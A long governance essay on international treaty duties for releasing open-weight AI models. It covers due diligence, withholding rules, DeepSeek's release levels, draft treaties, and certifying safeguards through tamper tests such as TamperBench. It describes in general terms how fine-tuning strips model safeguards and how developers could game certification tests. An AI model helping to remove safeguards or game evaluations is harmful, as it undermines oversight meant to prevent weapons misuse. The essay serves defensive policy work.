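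The harm is also *foreseeable*, because a government with an AI industry should know to ask about tampering, even though it has not seen the company's results. But it could not reasonably have foreseen an attack that somebody invents two years later. A tribunal would have to judge the government on what it could have known before release, which is difficult for judges who already know that the release ended badly.

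The safeguards a government should expect depend partly on the *state of knowledge*. Filtering was an affordable and comparatively durable option for biology, so a careful official would ask why the company had not used it. If the official instead feared conversion into a military planning assistant, there would be no comparable safeguard to suggest. Reasonable care would then mean testing the model, notifying other states and considering carefully whether to allow the release.

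The government's *capacity* is unusually uneven. It has a great deal of power over the company until the release, but no influence over most of the people who might convert the model. By the reasoning of *Bosnia v. Serbia*, one might expect little of the government if its influence over those people were all that mattered.

Technical capacity may be scarcer. The American government's testing centre receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A single tampering test with a two-million-dollar computing budget, within the seven-figure range that OpenAI allowed for gpt-oss, would use a fifth of the centre's annual budget. A middle-sized state could hardly repeat such a test for every release, but it could make the company pay for the test and have outsiders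 supervise it.

### What a careful state would require

From these factors and the cases, one can work out fairly concretely what the government should have had in place:

1. *A law on release.* The law must cover the publication of weights, even where the company offers no online service, and give an authority the power to delay or refuse a release.
2. *Notice before training.* A developer cannot filter its data after the model is finished. The authority therefore has to hear about a very large training run before it starts, and again at least 60 days before release.
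3. *Tests of the altered model.* Testers should fine-tune the exact weights the company plans to publish, with a budget that matches the converters the government can foresee. They should switch off every protection that will not go out with the download.
4. *The best practicable safeguard.* If a developer leaves out a safeguard that is affordable and has held up in independent tests, it should have to justify the omission in writing.
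5. *A comparison with public models.* The authority should fine-tune the strongest public models in the same way, to see how much danger the release would add.
6. *A reasoned decision.* The authority should record what it knew, what it decided and why. A tribunal could then judge the decision without relying on memories formed after a disaster.
7. *Notice to other parties.* The risk crosses borders within minutes of release, so other governments need the main findings in time to object or prepare. Details that would help a converter should stay confidential.
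8. *Vigilance after release.* The authority should collect reports of misuse and watch for altered copies, mainly to inform its decision on the next model.

In the example, the government has none of this. If someone uses the model to develop a weapon, the government will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

If the government had done everything on the list and the tests had confirmed the company's results, the outcome would be less clear. The severity of the harm and the government's power to stop the release are both reasons for refusal. But the government might argue that the model would speed up vaccine research or that a rival abroad was about to publish something similar, and a tribunal could be reluctant to overrule it. In the worst cases, due diligence makes refusal likely but does not expressly require it, whereas a withholding rule would make refusal automatic.

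### What governments ask of developers now

To decide what a reasonable state would do, a tribunal would naturally look at what states actually do. Under the 2025 climate opinion, it may also consider non-binding standards. State practice is weak evidence that states feel legally bound, especially when a scheme is voluntary, but better evidence of what they can manage.

The European Union asks the most of developers. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from these duties. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a company can fulfil them. Signatories assess the risk that a model will help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,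 among other dangers. They choose safeguards that are robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how they plan to distribute the model. They proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

The Code therefore treats fine-tuning as something a careful developer plans for. Its weakness is that each company largely decides for itself what risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, which gives these duties more force.

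The American scheme is much less demanding. Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, the scheme cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The benchmark does not cover biology.

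The reported exclusion of open-weight models was in doubt almost immediately. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the officials who told companies about the exclusion on 4 August also said an extension was under consideration. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) then relayed a Wired report that the scheme would include open models once they reached the frontier. This was still only a plan, and iXBT's *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза*, a Russian account of the Wired report, noted that the government had published neither a revised text nor any thresholds. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework officials had finalised in August was still not public in September. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return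 to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reported that a White House official reaffirmed the administration's "strong support" for open-weight models on 24 November, but this does not settle whether the administration will test them.

Officials should test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, because users can remove them. AI companies have already given American testers versions of their models with reduced guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A common argument for leaving open-weight models out of government review is that testing removable safeguards is pointless, but that is not a reason to skip testing the models without them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of closed models too. This is true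 but not his best point, because the developer of a closed model can refuse or monitor fine-tuning on its own servers.

The separate White House accord on AI, which companies including Meta and OpenAI signed in September, adds little on conversion. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The internal controls they promised are meant to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly, not to stop outsiders from retraining a published model.

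China's clearest official statement of the danger is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers cannot repair every copy. The Chinese government could therefore hardly claim in a dispute that it had not foreseen tampering.

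The framework also calls for grading risks by how capable an AI system is and where and how widely it is used, and for matching the measures to the grade. The criteria do not include whether the weights are public. Chinese scholars have proposed going further. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier plan by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities, submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would prohibit publishing any model whose weights could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons.

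In August, Cheung and Wang found that this debate had not yet led to legislation, although the Ministry of Commerce had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on the most advanced models. Framework 3.0 is guidance from a standards committee and does not make the three tiers law. DeepSeek's December policy on testing downloadable models suggests that a leading company thinks such tests are feasible, but a company's policy is not state practice.

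A complaining state could use this evidence to argue that a careful government has dangerous models tested before release, and that the tests should include fine-tuning. The state could not yet show that governments generally require safeguards to withstand those tests.

Companies' own practice sets an even lower standard, since hardly any report tampering tests, but common practice need not define reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Tugs did not yet customarily carry such radios, but the court held that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. A treaty tribunal could reason the same way about tampering tests, which often cost much less than the model being tested.

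### Vagueness, weak states and self-judging

Arms controllers prefer obligations they can check by counting, which they can't do with a duty of reasonable care. Two honest governments could examine the same model and disagree about whether to allow its release, and a dishonest government could always produce assessments to make it appear that it had taken care.

Arms control offers a precedent for such a duty, though its record is mixed. Under Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, a state must assess whether weapons it exports could be used for serious violations of humanitarian law, and must refuse the export if the risk is "overriding". In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London, applying similar British criteria, ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia, because ministers had not tried to establish whether earlier Saudi air strikes in Yemen broke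 the law. The government then carried out the assessment, concluded that any violations were isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in 2020. Under a duty of care, the government had to consider the evidence but kept considerable freedom in what to conclude.

The best way to make the duty of care less vague is probably to add a short list of minimum steps, such as notice, a tampering test and a written decision. A state that skipped any of them would automatically be in breach. The general duty would still cover dangers the drafters had not thought of, and would stop a government from treating the list as all it had to do.

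Another objection is that due diligence takes a state's means into account and so demands less of weaker states. Developers could then publish from whichever country had the least capable regulator. The seabed chamber faced the same problem. To prevent the spread of sponsoring "states of convenience", it held in paragraphs 158 and 159 that the general rules on sponsors' duties and liability apply equally to developed and developing states. The climate opinions allow more variation, but the International Court of Justice added that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

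For AI models, equal minimum steps seem fairer than they may sound, since few poor states have a company that can train a frontier model. A state that lacks testers can ask another party to test its models, but this would require more cooperation than even close allies now manage. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, citing Politico, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to give new models to Britain's testing institute until American officials had tested them. The treaty would have to guarantee access to foreign testers, with rules to protect trade secrets.

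Legally, a state does not judge its own diligence, though the objection that each state will do so is the hardest to answer. Both climate opinions treat the standard as objective, and ITLOS stated in paragraph 257 that such an obligation does not depend largely on a state's discretion. Serbia, for example, did not get to decide whether it had done enough.

But Serbia lost because the Court had jurisdiction over it under Article IX of the Genocide Convention. The United States and China both joined that convention with reservations to Article IX, so neither can be sued there under the convention without its consent. They would probably demand the same freedom in a treaty on AI. Without a tribunal, other parties would have to assess a state's diligence from its published reasons, which would be very hard if the threshold were classified and the framework unpublished. A panel of experts with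 access to the test results could at least issue non-binding findings, and that might be the most outside review either country would accept.

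## A duty to withhold a model when no safeguard passes

Under a *withholding rule*, a state may not let a developer release a model's weights until the model has passed a stated safety test. If no safeguard enables the model to pass, the weights stay private. A careful government might reach the same decision through due diligence, but it would first have to weigh the danger against vaccine research, foreign competition and any other concerns the company raised. With a withholding rule, the treaty parties do most of that weighing once, when they write the test.

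The clause could be short: *No party shall allow the release of a covered model that has not passed the test in the annex. A developer whose model fails may improve it and submit it again.*

The withholding rule resembles the budget clause, since both depend on whether the model resists a stated attack. But a state breaches the withholding rule as soon as the weights go online without a pass on record, whereas a state that skipped the test would breach the budget clause only if the model turned out to be convertible. A state that relied on an honest pass does not breach the withholding rule if somebody later finds a better attack.

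### Bans, caps and stages

A total ban forbids the release of every covered model, however well protected, so developers gain nothing by building better safeguards. An absolute result clause has the same effect, though it is not worded as a ban. A capability cap is narrower but also ignores safeguards. For example, a model that excels at programming but has never learned about pathogens would exceed a cap on general ability, yet it could pass a withholding test on biological weapons.

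In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and eventually publishes the weights unless someone finds a reason to stop. A withholding rule keeps the weights private unless the model passes.

The rule could work as follows:

1. Testers attack the exact weights the developer wants to publish, using the attack budget in the annex.
2. They measure how much the attacked model helps with each prohibited purpose. If it stays below the danger level on all of them, the developer may release it.
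3. If it reaches the danger level on any purpose, the authority checks whether the treaty makes an exception, for instance for models no more dangerous than those already public.
4. If no exception applies, the developer keeps the weights. It may offer the model online, or change it and return to step 1.

Suppose the test rates how much a model helps with biological weapons on a scale from 0 to 100, the danger level is 60, and the strongest public model scores 40 after the attack. A new model that scores 25 may be released without a safeguard, and so may one that scores 40, the same as the strongest public model. But if the strongest public model scored 65, a new model with the same score would fail step 2, and its release would depend on the exception in step 3.

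A frontier model that scores 75 has to stay private. Its developer could filter biology out of the next training run, bring the score down to 50 and publish the new model, even if it beat every public model at everything else. If the treaty also listed operational planning, the developer would not have a remedy like this.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is the closest thing to a withholding rule at a leading open-weight developer. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the company's published 12-page summary. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

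Before a release, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the chosen channel's protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*). It does this separately for the online service and for the download, which it assesses with the service's filters switched off.

DeepSeek then grades the model in each area, whatever its overall ranking, against the strongest downloadable models and the leading closed ones. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* sets out the levels:

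- *L1* models are weaker in the area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish their weights once they pass the applicable safety assessment.
- *L2* models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. DeepSeek must compare the remaining risk with its "red lines", apply mitigations and get approval from a new ethics committee.
- *L3* models match or beat the frontier. DeepSeek may publish them only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines and the company records it internally. The committee must approve these releases as well.

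For L2, 程 adds that DeepSeek must prioritize mitigations that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. Exame explains that the *margin of safety* required at L3 is the gap between the risk that remains after all protections and the risk the company considers unacceptable. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek's options include pausing the release, switching to another version or removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Similar to the last option, Alibaba and Tencent have already released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

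This is a considerable step for the industry. Actualno cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found that only about 31 (3.6%) came with published safety results. DeepSeek now promises a model card with every release, including test results and the reasons for the decision. It also commissioned an outside evaluation of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and the safety organisation Concordia AI published that evaluation in November.

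But the company still makes the most important decisions. It sets its own red lines, which it says rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. 程 wonders how anyone will quantify the margin. The committee has at least seven members, from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts only when necessary. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

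A model's level also depends on how capable competitors' models are. Suppose that in biology the strongest open model scores 40 and the frontier is at 70, so a DeepSeek model that scores 45 is L2. If a rival releases an open model that scores 50, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before. A model that scores 72 would drop from L3 to L2 if a closed competitor reached 85. DeepSeek would still have to do the red-line analysis at L2, so that drop would reduce scrutiny but not end it.

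A treaty could keep much of this structure, especially the grading by area and the separate decision on weights. It would have to replace the moving levels with a fixed danger level in an annex, and the internal committee with an authority that doesn't profit from the release. The authority would need the full results, because other states can't use a margin that is only recorded internally. Its testers would also have to fine-tune away the model's refusals, not just switch off the service's filters. The four risk areas would not cover ChatBIT's military question-answering unless the parties added it.

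### Releasing in stages

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would use for disinformation. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and watched for misuse in between. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so the staging delayed public access to such a model by six months at most.

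Zhipu, another Chinese developer, released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. For a treaty, stages based on access are more useful than stages based on size. A developer can offer the model online, then give the weights to approved laboratories, and later let everyone download them. The online stage shows what users ask for, but reveals little about what they could do by fine-tuning. The laboratories can study fine-tuning, though they may leak the weights. When Meta gave the first Llama to approved researchers in 2023, someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

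*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered scheme in which the degree of openness depends on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety". Developers would open a model only when there was credible evidence that its risks could be mitigated, and would otherwise restrict access. Like a withholding rule, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. However, the paper only makes recommendations to developers, evaluators and governments, so a state that ignored them would not breach any obligation.

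They also point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent one after minimal evaluation. A treaty could solve this problem, but DeepSeek's policy can't, however strictly the company follows it.

### Why withhold

The case for withholding a model is that a state cannot take back a dangerous one after releasing it. If the state withholds a model that is actually safe, it loses a year of benefits but can release the model the following year.

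For example, suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefits a year, but has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that costs $500 billion. Releasing it carries an expected loss of $5 billion. If another year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, it makes sense to forgo $1 billion of benefits to find out. Reliable safeguards would reduce the 1% chance and weaken the case for waiting, but outside testers have so far broken nearly every safeguard they have tested, at little cost.

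The calculation depends on learning something during the year. If the tests remain inconclusive, the same argument can justify withholding the model every following year. A withholding rule therefore needs a test that a good enough model can pass and a deadline for the authority's answer.

Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly. The warning applies to stronger models, but years of harmless releases are still some evidence about models of the same strength. That is a reason to set the danger level by capability and leave weaker models alone.

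### What withholding costs

In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed an open letter defending open weights with serious arguments about defensive use, transparency and competition.

The defensive argument is strongest in cybersecurity. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can search its own software for flaws without sending patient records or a list of its weaknesses to a supplier. According to 程, DeepSeek makes the related point that defences users can customise make society less dependent on any single point of failure. A state could answer that defenders should get a withheld model online or under a confidentiality agreement. This would work for large banks and software companies, which have staff to handle the paperwork, but it would work less well for a small hospital. The argument is weaker in biology because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, whereas a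 hospital can patch software in days.

Transparency matters for the treaty itself, because outside researchers such as Hossain and colleagues need the weights to test whether safeguards work. Giving approved researchers access would help, but developers may choose lenient ones, so the authority should decide who gets access.

A withholding rule would leave the most capable models with a few companies that can raise prices or cut customers off. States without a frontier developer would suffer most, because their hospitals and armies would depend on foreign suppliers. The economic loss is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues concede that studies of open-weight models are scarce, and instead cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. The rule would put little of that at risk, because it would block only models that failed the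 test, though those might be the models that companies most want.

### When an equal model is already public

The most difficult objection to withholding is that models no more dangerous than those already public should be exempt. A converter who cannot get the new model will use one that is already public, so the world loses the benefits of the release and gains hardly any safety.

For a single release, this argument is sound if the models are equally capable for the specific purpose in question after fine-tuning and cost the same to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At two bytes each, that is 5.6 terabytes, far more than an ordinary workstation can run. A model with the same dangerous abilities at a hundredth of the size would make them available to many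 more people, so its developer couldn't fairly claim that releasing it added nothing.

The argument fails when everyone relies on it. Suppose two companies each hold a model that scores 75, while the best public model scores 40. Each says that its own restraint would be pointless because the other is about to publish. Both publish, and each can then cite the other's release as proof that it was right. If both had held back, nobody could have downloaded a model that scored 75. Transformer warned in 2025 that careless Chinese releases would encourage American companies to reason this way. A treaty can prevent this by comparing a new model only with models that anyone can download on the day of the test, so that no company could justify a release by pointing to a rival's rumoured plans.

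Small steps are harder to deal with. No test can reliably tell a score of 60 from one of 61, so an exception for equal models needs some tolerance, say 5%. Suppose a non-party publishes a model that scores 60, and nine developers in party states then use the full tolerance one after another. The ninth model scores

60 × 1.05⁹ ≈ 93

although none was more than 5% more dangerous than the one before. Wallace and colleagues warned of such a series when they assessed gpt-oss, and DeepSeek's policy requires the company to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

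The remedy is to freeze the baseline. If the annex names the public model that scores 60 as the baseline, the exception cannot admit a model that scores more than 63, whatever developers publish afterwards, unless the parties vote to raise it. Developers in the treaty states will have to wait while a stronger foreign model circulates, and they will complain with some justification. If withholding had become pointless, the parties could raise the baseline, but they would do so openly in a single decision rather than by accident over nine releases.

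If a company in a party state breaks the rule by publishing a model that scores 80 and has no pass, other states may reasonably ask to let their developers catch up. The exception should not apply to the company's home state, which could otherwise break the rule with one model and lawfully publish the next.

Withholding a model can be useful even if an equally capable one will eventually appear. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap may be smaller now, since Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard within a day of its release. But a few months would let software companies use the withheld model to find and fix flaws before attackers had one as capable.

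### Two draft treaties

Existing draft AI treaties mostly regulate making models, not publishing them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to stop superintelligence from being developed. The draft is meant as an illustration, and its numbers are openly guesses. Article IV prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or training a finished model further with more than 10²³. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international agency, which may demand the trained model and order a pause. Runs below 10²² need not be reported.

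For frontier models this is far stricter than a withholding rule, because developers could not train them at all. But Article IV contains no rule on publishing weights, and its limits would hardly touch conversion. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the 13-billion-parameter Llama behind ChatBIT, trained on one or two trillion tokens, took about 10²³ operations. Meta would have had to report the run but could have completed it unless the agency objected. The heaviest attack by O'Brien and colleagues, with 300 million tokens on a model of 6.9 billion parameters, took

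6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

operations, about 1/800 of the level at which reporting begins. It also ran on two chips, while the draft requires declared facilities only for clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An army could therefore convert a published model of this size without coming near any of these limits.

If the agency doesn't respond to a reported training run within 30 days or extend the deadline, its silence counts as approval. Copying this rule for the release of weights would be dangerous, because an agency that acts late can still pause training but cannot recall released weights. A withholding rule should treat silence as a refusal, with a right of appeal so that a slow authority cannot block a model indefinitely.

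The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, is closer in form to a withholding rule. Above a threshold of computing power, audits would cover developers' models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. But this condition applies to development, and the proposal's summary has no separate rule on publishing weights. A model could pass the audits because its developer guarded it well, then lose that protection when the developer published the weights. To prevent this, the treaty would need a second audit before release, in which the institutes disregarded the developer's security.

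## Certifying a safeguard: what is tested and what the certificate says

Before a release, a developer has to show its government that it has met the treaty duty, and the government may have to show the other parties. They usually do this with a *certificate*, a formal statement by an authorised body that a specific model had a certain safeguard, or passed a certain test, on a given date.

An *application certificate* states that the developer applied a safeguard, for instance that it ran the filter in Schedule A over all its training data. A *performance certificate* states that testers attacked the finished model within a stated budget and could not make it dangerous. A model can qualify for either one without the other. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues filtered would have qualified for an application certificate, although about $80 of computing undid the filtering. A model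 too weak to help with any weapon could qualify for a performance certificate with no safeguard. Hossain and colleagues saw a milder effect of low capability in TamperBench. After malicious tampering, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters had a lower average harmfulness score than one with 8 billion (0.76 against 0.84). The smaller model refused about as rarely, but its answers were less specific and convincing.

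### Which obligation each certificate supports

An application certificate suits a treaty that prescribes measures, because it only has to establish that the developer took the listed steps. The certifier works from the developer's records. For filtering, it can rerun the filter on the training data and check that the filter flags nothing, which takes little computing power compared with training. But the certifier can only check the data it receives, and a dishonest developer could also train on data it doesn't disclose. Casper and colleagues describe research on "proof of training", which aims to verify that a model went through a training process with stated properties. Such methods might eventually allow certifiers to detect undisclosed training data.

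A performance certificate suits the budget clause and the withholding rule because both depend on a performance test. Under a due diligence standard, either certificate is evidence that the government took care, though a tribunal could still ask whether the test it relied on was sensible. Neither certificate can show compliance with an absolute clause.

Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" function, meaning that they cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe (quoted in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Testers can support a certificate that makes the much smaller claim that a model resisted certain attacks at a certain cost.

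### How a performance test works

Testers start by fixing the attack budget. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure attacks in several ways, including tokens, training steps, computing power and effort. Steps are a poor unit for a treaty because an attack of 1,000 steps could involve 8,000 examples or 512,000, depending on whether each step uses 8 or 512. The cost of computing is easier to compare, provided the annex also fixes the data, the number of attempts and the skill of the team.

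The budget should reflect what all the people the treaty is meant to stop might spend together. Its ceiling is the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. A popular model attracts many attackers, and one who succeeds can share the result with the rest. If 1,000 people each spend $500 on different attacks, they explore about as much as one team with $500,000 (less in practice, because they will repeat one another's attempts).

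The testers then choose the kinds of tampering. Four of the nine in TamperBench are ordinary fine-tuning, which trains either all the weights or only a LoRA adapter, on either harmless or harmful data. A fifth uses harmful examples in other languages. Three more combine harmful examples with special cues, such as a trigger phrase, a writing style or instructions that conflict with refusing. The last alters the model's internal representation of a request while the model runs, without changing the weights.

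Testing too few kinds of attack can make a certificate badly misleading. One of the defended Llama models, trained with a variant of circuit breaking called CRL, had an average score of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning but a worst score of 0.87 across all attacks. A certifier who tested only harmless fine-tuning would have thought it fairly safe. Even testing nine kinds of attack leaves gaps. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, including pruning (removing some of the weights), quantisation (rounding them to save memory) and merging (combining them with another model's). They report that researchers have not yet tried these as attacks on tamper-resistant models. Testers should also give filtered models relevant documents, since O'Brien and colleagues found that this brought back hazardous answers.

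Each kind of tampering has settings, such as the number of steps and how far each step moves the weights. An attack that fails at one setting may succeed at another, and TamperBench's 40 trials of each kind may miss the settings that work. If 1% of settings would break the safeguard and the testers picked at random, they would miss them all with probability

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

and would need about 300 trials to bring this down to 5%. TamperBench's search program uses earlier results to choose later settings, so it should do better than random choice, but how much better depends on the safeguard.

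The testers also disregard any attacked copy that has lost too much usefulness. TamperBench allows a relative loss of 10% on MMLU-Pro, so a model that scored 45% before the attack must still score at least 40.5%. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so a score near 45% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, almost as large as the permitted loss. Using the same questions before and after the attack makes the comparison more precise, and an official test could use more questions.

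A developer could also exploit the limit. If a self-destructing method such as SEAM always reduced the attacked copy's general ability by 11%, the testers would have to disregard every successful attack, and the model would pass even if the attacked copies still gave excellent advice on pathogens. A weapons programme would not care about losses in unrelated subjects such as history. The treaty should therefore require testers to measure usefulness mainly on the tasks needed for the prohibited purpose, or to test at several limits. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss, harmfulness rose further.

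Finally, the testers score the remaining copies and report the worst result. An average would overstate the model's resistance, because a converter who finds one effective attack has no reason to use the others. The certificate also has to name the grader, because the same undefended Llama model averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks with one grading program and 0.76 with another.

Neither grader measures whether an answer would work in a laboratory. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests starting from an experiment that would convince everyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help, and then designing a practical test based on it. Nobody could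 run that trial as described, but volunteers could attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills.

### A pass mark of 0.3

Under TamperBench's protocol, testers make

9 × 40 = 360

runs per model. Suppose a treaty adopted this protocol and set the pass mark at 0.3. A model would then pass only if no attacked copy that kept at least 90% of its usefulness scored above 0.3. All 21 models in the study would fail, because the worst score of each was above 0.74. Mistral-7B-Base would have failed before anyone tampered with it, with a score of 0.31. The parties could raise the mark until some models passed, but they would then be certifying models that give detailed answers to most harmful requests.

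A smaller attack budget can change whether a model passes at the same mark. Under the weakened attack that Hossain and colleagues tried, a Qwen model with Booster would pass at 0.07 and a Llama model with a version of TAR would pass at 0.22, but another Llama model, with Booster, would fail at 0.41. All three would fail under the full-strength attack.

Searching over configurations of a stronger attack also costs more. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues cost about $100 a run. At that price, 360 runs would cost $36,000, but at $2 million a run they would cost $720 million. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which attack configurations are essential and which are redundant, so testers can't safely cut the number of runs. A reasonable compromise would be to search widely with cheap attacks, then spend most of the budget on the few that came closest to working.

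### The budget, the date and the expiry

A pass shows that one team did not succeed within its budget. It is no evidence about a team with ten times the money, or about a method that somebody invents the following year. A careful certificate might therefore read:

*In February 2027, the testing authority of State A attacked the weights with fingerprint 7f3a…c21. It spent $400,000 on computing and made 1,200 runs, using the kinds of tampering in Schedule C and its own biology dataset. Among the copies that remained useful, the most dangerous scored 24 for help with biological weapons, against a danger level of 60. The developer may release these weights until 30 April 2027. This certificate does not cover larger budgets, other purposes or altered copies.*

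The fingerprint is a short string computed from the file using a standard formula. Changing even one weight changes the string, so nobody can attach the certificate to a different model. Developers often publish compressed versions, which have rounded weights, alongside the full one. Rounding can weaken a safeguard, so each version needs its own test.

The date matters because attacks get cheaper. Suppose the parties want models to resist a $100,000 attack, and the testers spent $400,000. If the cost of a given attack halves every two years, the margin lasts

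2 × log₂(400,000 / 100,000) = 4 years.

After that, an attacker with $100,000 can mount a stronger attack than any the testers tried. A new method could eliminate the margin much sooner, so the parties should set a shorter period than the formula gives.

Expiry has less effect on a released model than on most certified products. When a lift's certificate expires, the owner has to shut the lift down until it passes inspection. Nobody can shut down the copies of a released model, although others can keep testing them. The expiry date is mainly useful before release, because a developer that passes in February but wants to publish in December has to take the test again. After release, it stops the developer from advertising an outdated result.

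### Developers who train for the test

A developer that knows the test will prepare for it. For instance, tuning Booster and TAR against one weakened attack produced gains that disappeared when the attack was run at full strength. Casper and colleagues observe that current methods train models against only a narrow class of attacks, and that safeguards that withstand some kinds of tampering can fail against others.

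Testers could keep the test secret, as American officials do with their classified cyber benchmark. The developer could not tailor its model to the test, but it also could not check whether a failure was fair, and other states would have to take the result on trust. A published test would let the developer and other states check the result, but the developer could tailor its model to it. The parties can get much of the benefit of both by publishing the kinds of tampering, the budget and the pass mark, while the testers keep the training data and the harmful requests secret and replace them regularly.

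Repeated attempts are another way to pass without a better safeguard. If a poorly protected model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits it five times has a

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

chance of passing at least once. Each new submission should therefore face fresh data, as well as the attack that broke the previous version.

### Who should certify

The developer is the cheapest certifier and knows the model best. OpenAI, for example, could attack gpt-oss with its in-house training methods, which few outsiders could match. But the developer profits from a pass and may stop looking for weaknesses once the model passes. An accredited private auditor is more independent, though it may depend on developers for work. A national institute has public authority and perhaps access to secret knowledge about weapons, but it may have little money and some reason to favour the country's own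 companies. An international body would be more neutral, but states would be reluctant to give it their most dangerous test data.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and others, 2023), which Scholefield and colleagues include in their review, proposes that an international body certify whole jurisdictions. The body would check whether each state's regulation met common standards, and members would restrict AI-related trade with states that failed. This would take far fewer international inspectors than testing every model, but a state with a good regulator could still make a mistake about one model, and that mistake would be permanent once the weights were released.

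### California's auditors and verifiers

Two California laws of September 2026 are examples of the private option. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 adds a higher rank, the *independent verification organisation*, which is an auditor that the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI models. In an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly called such verifiers "effectively super-auditors".

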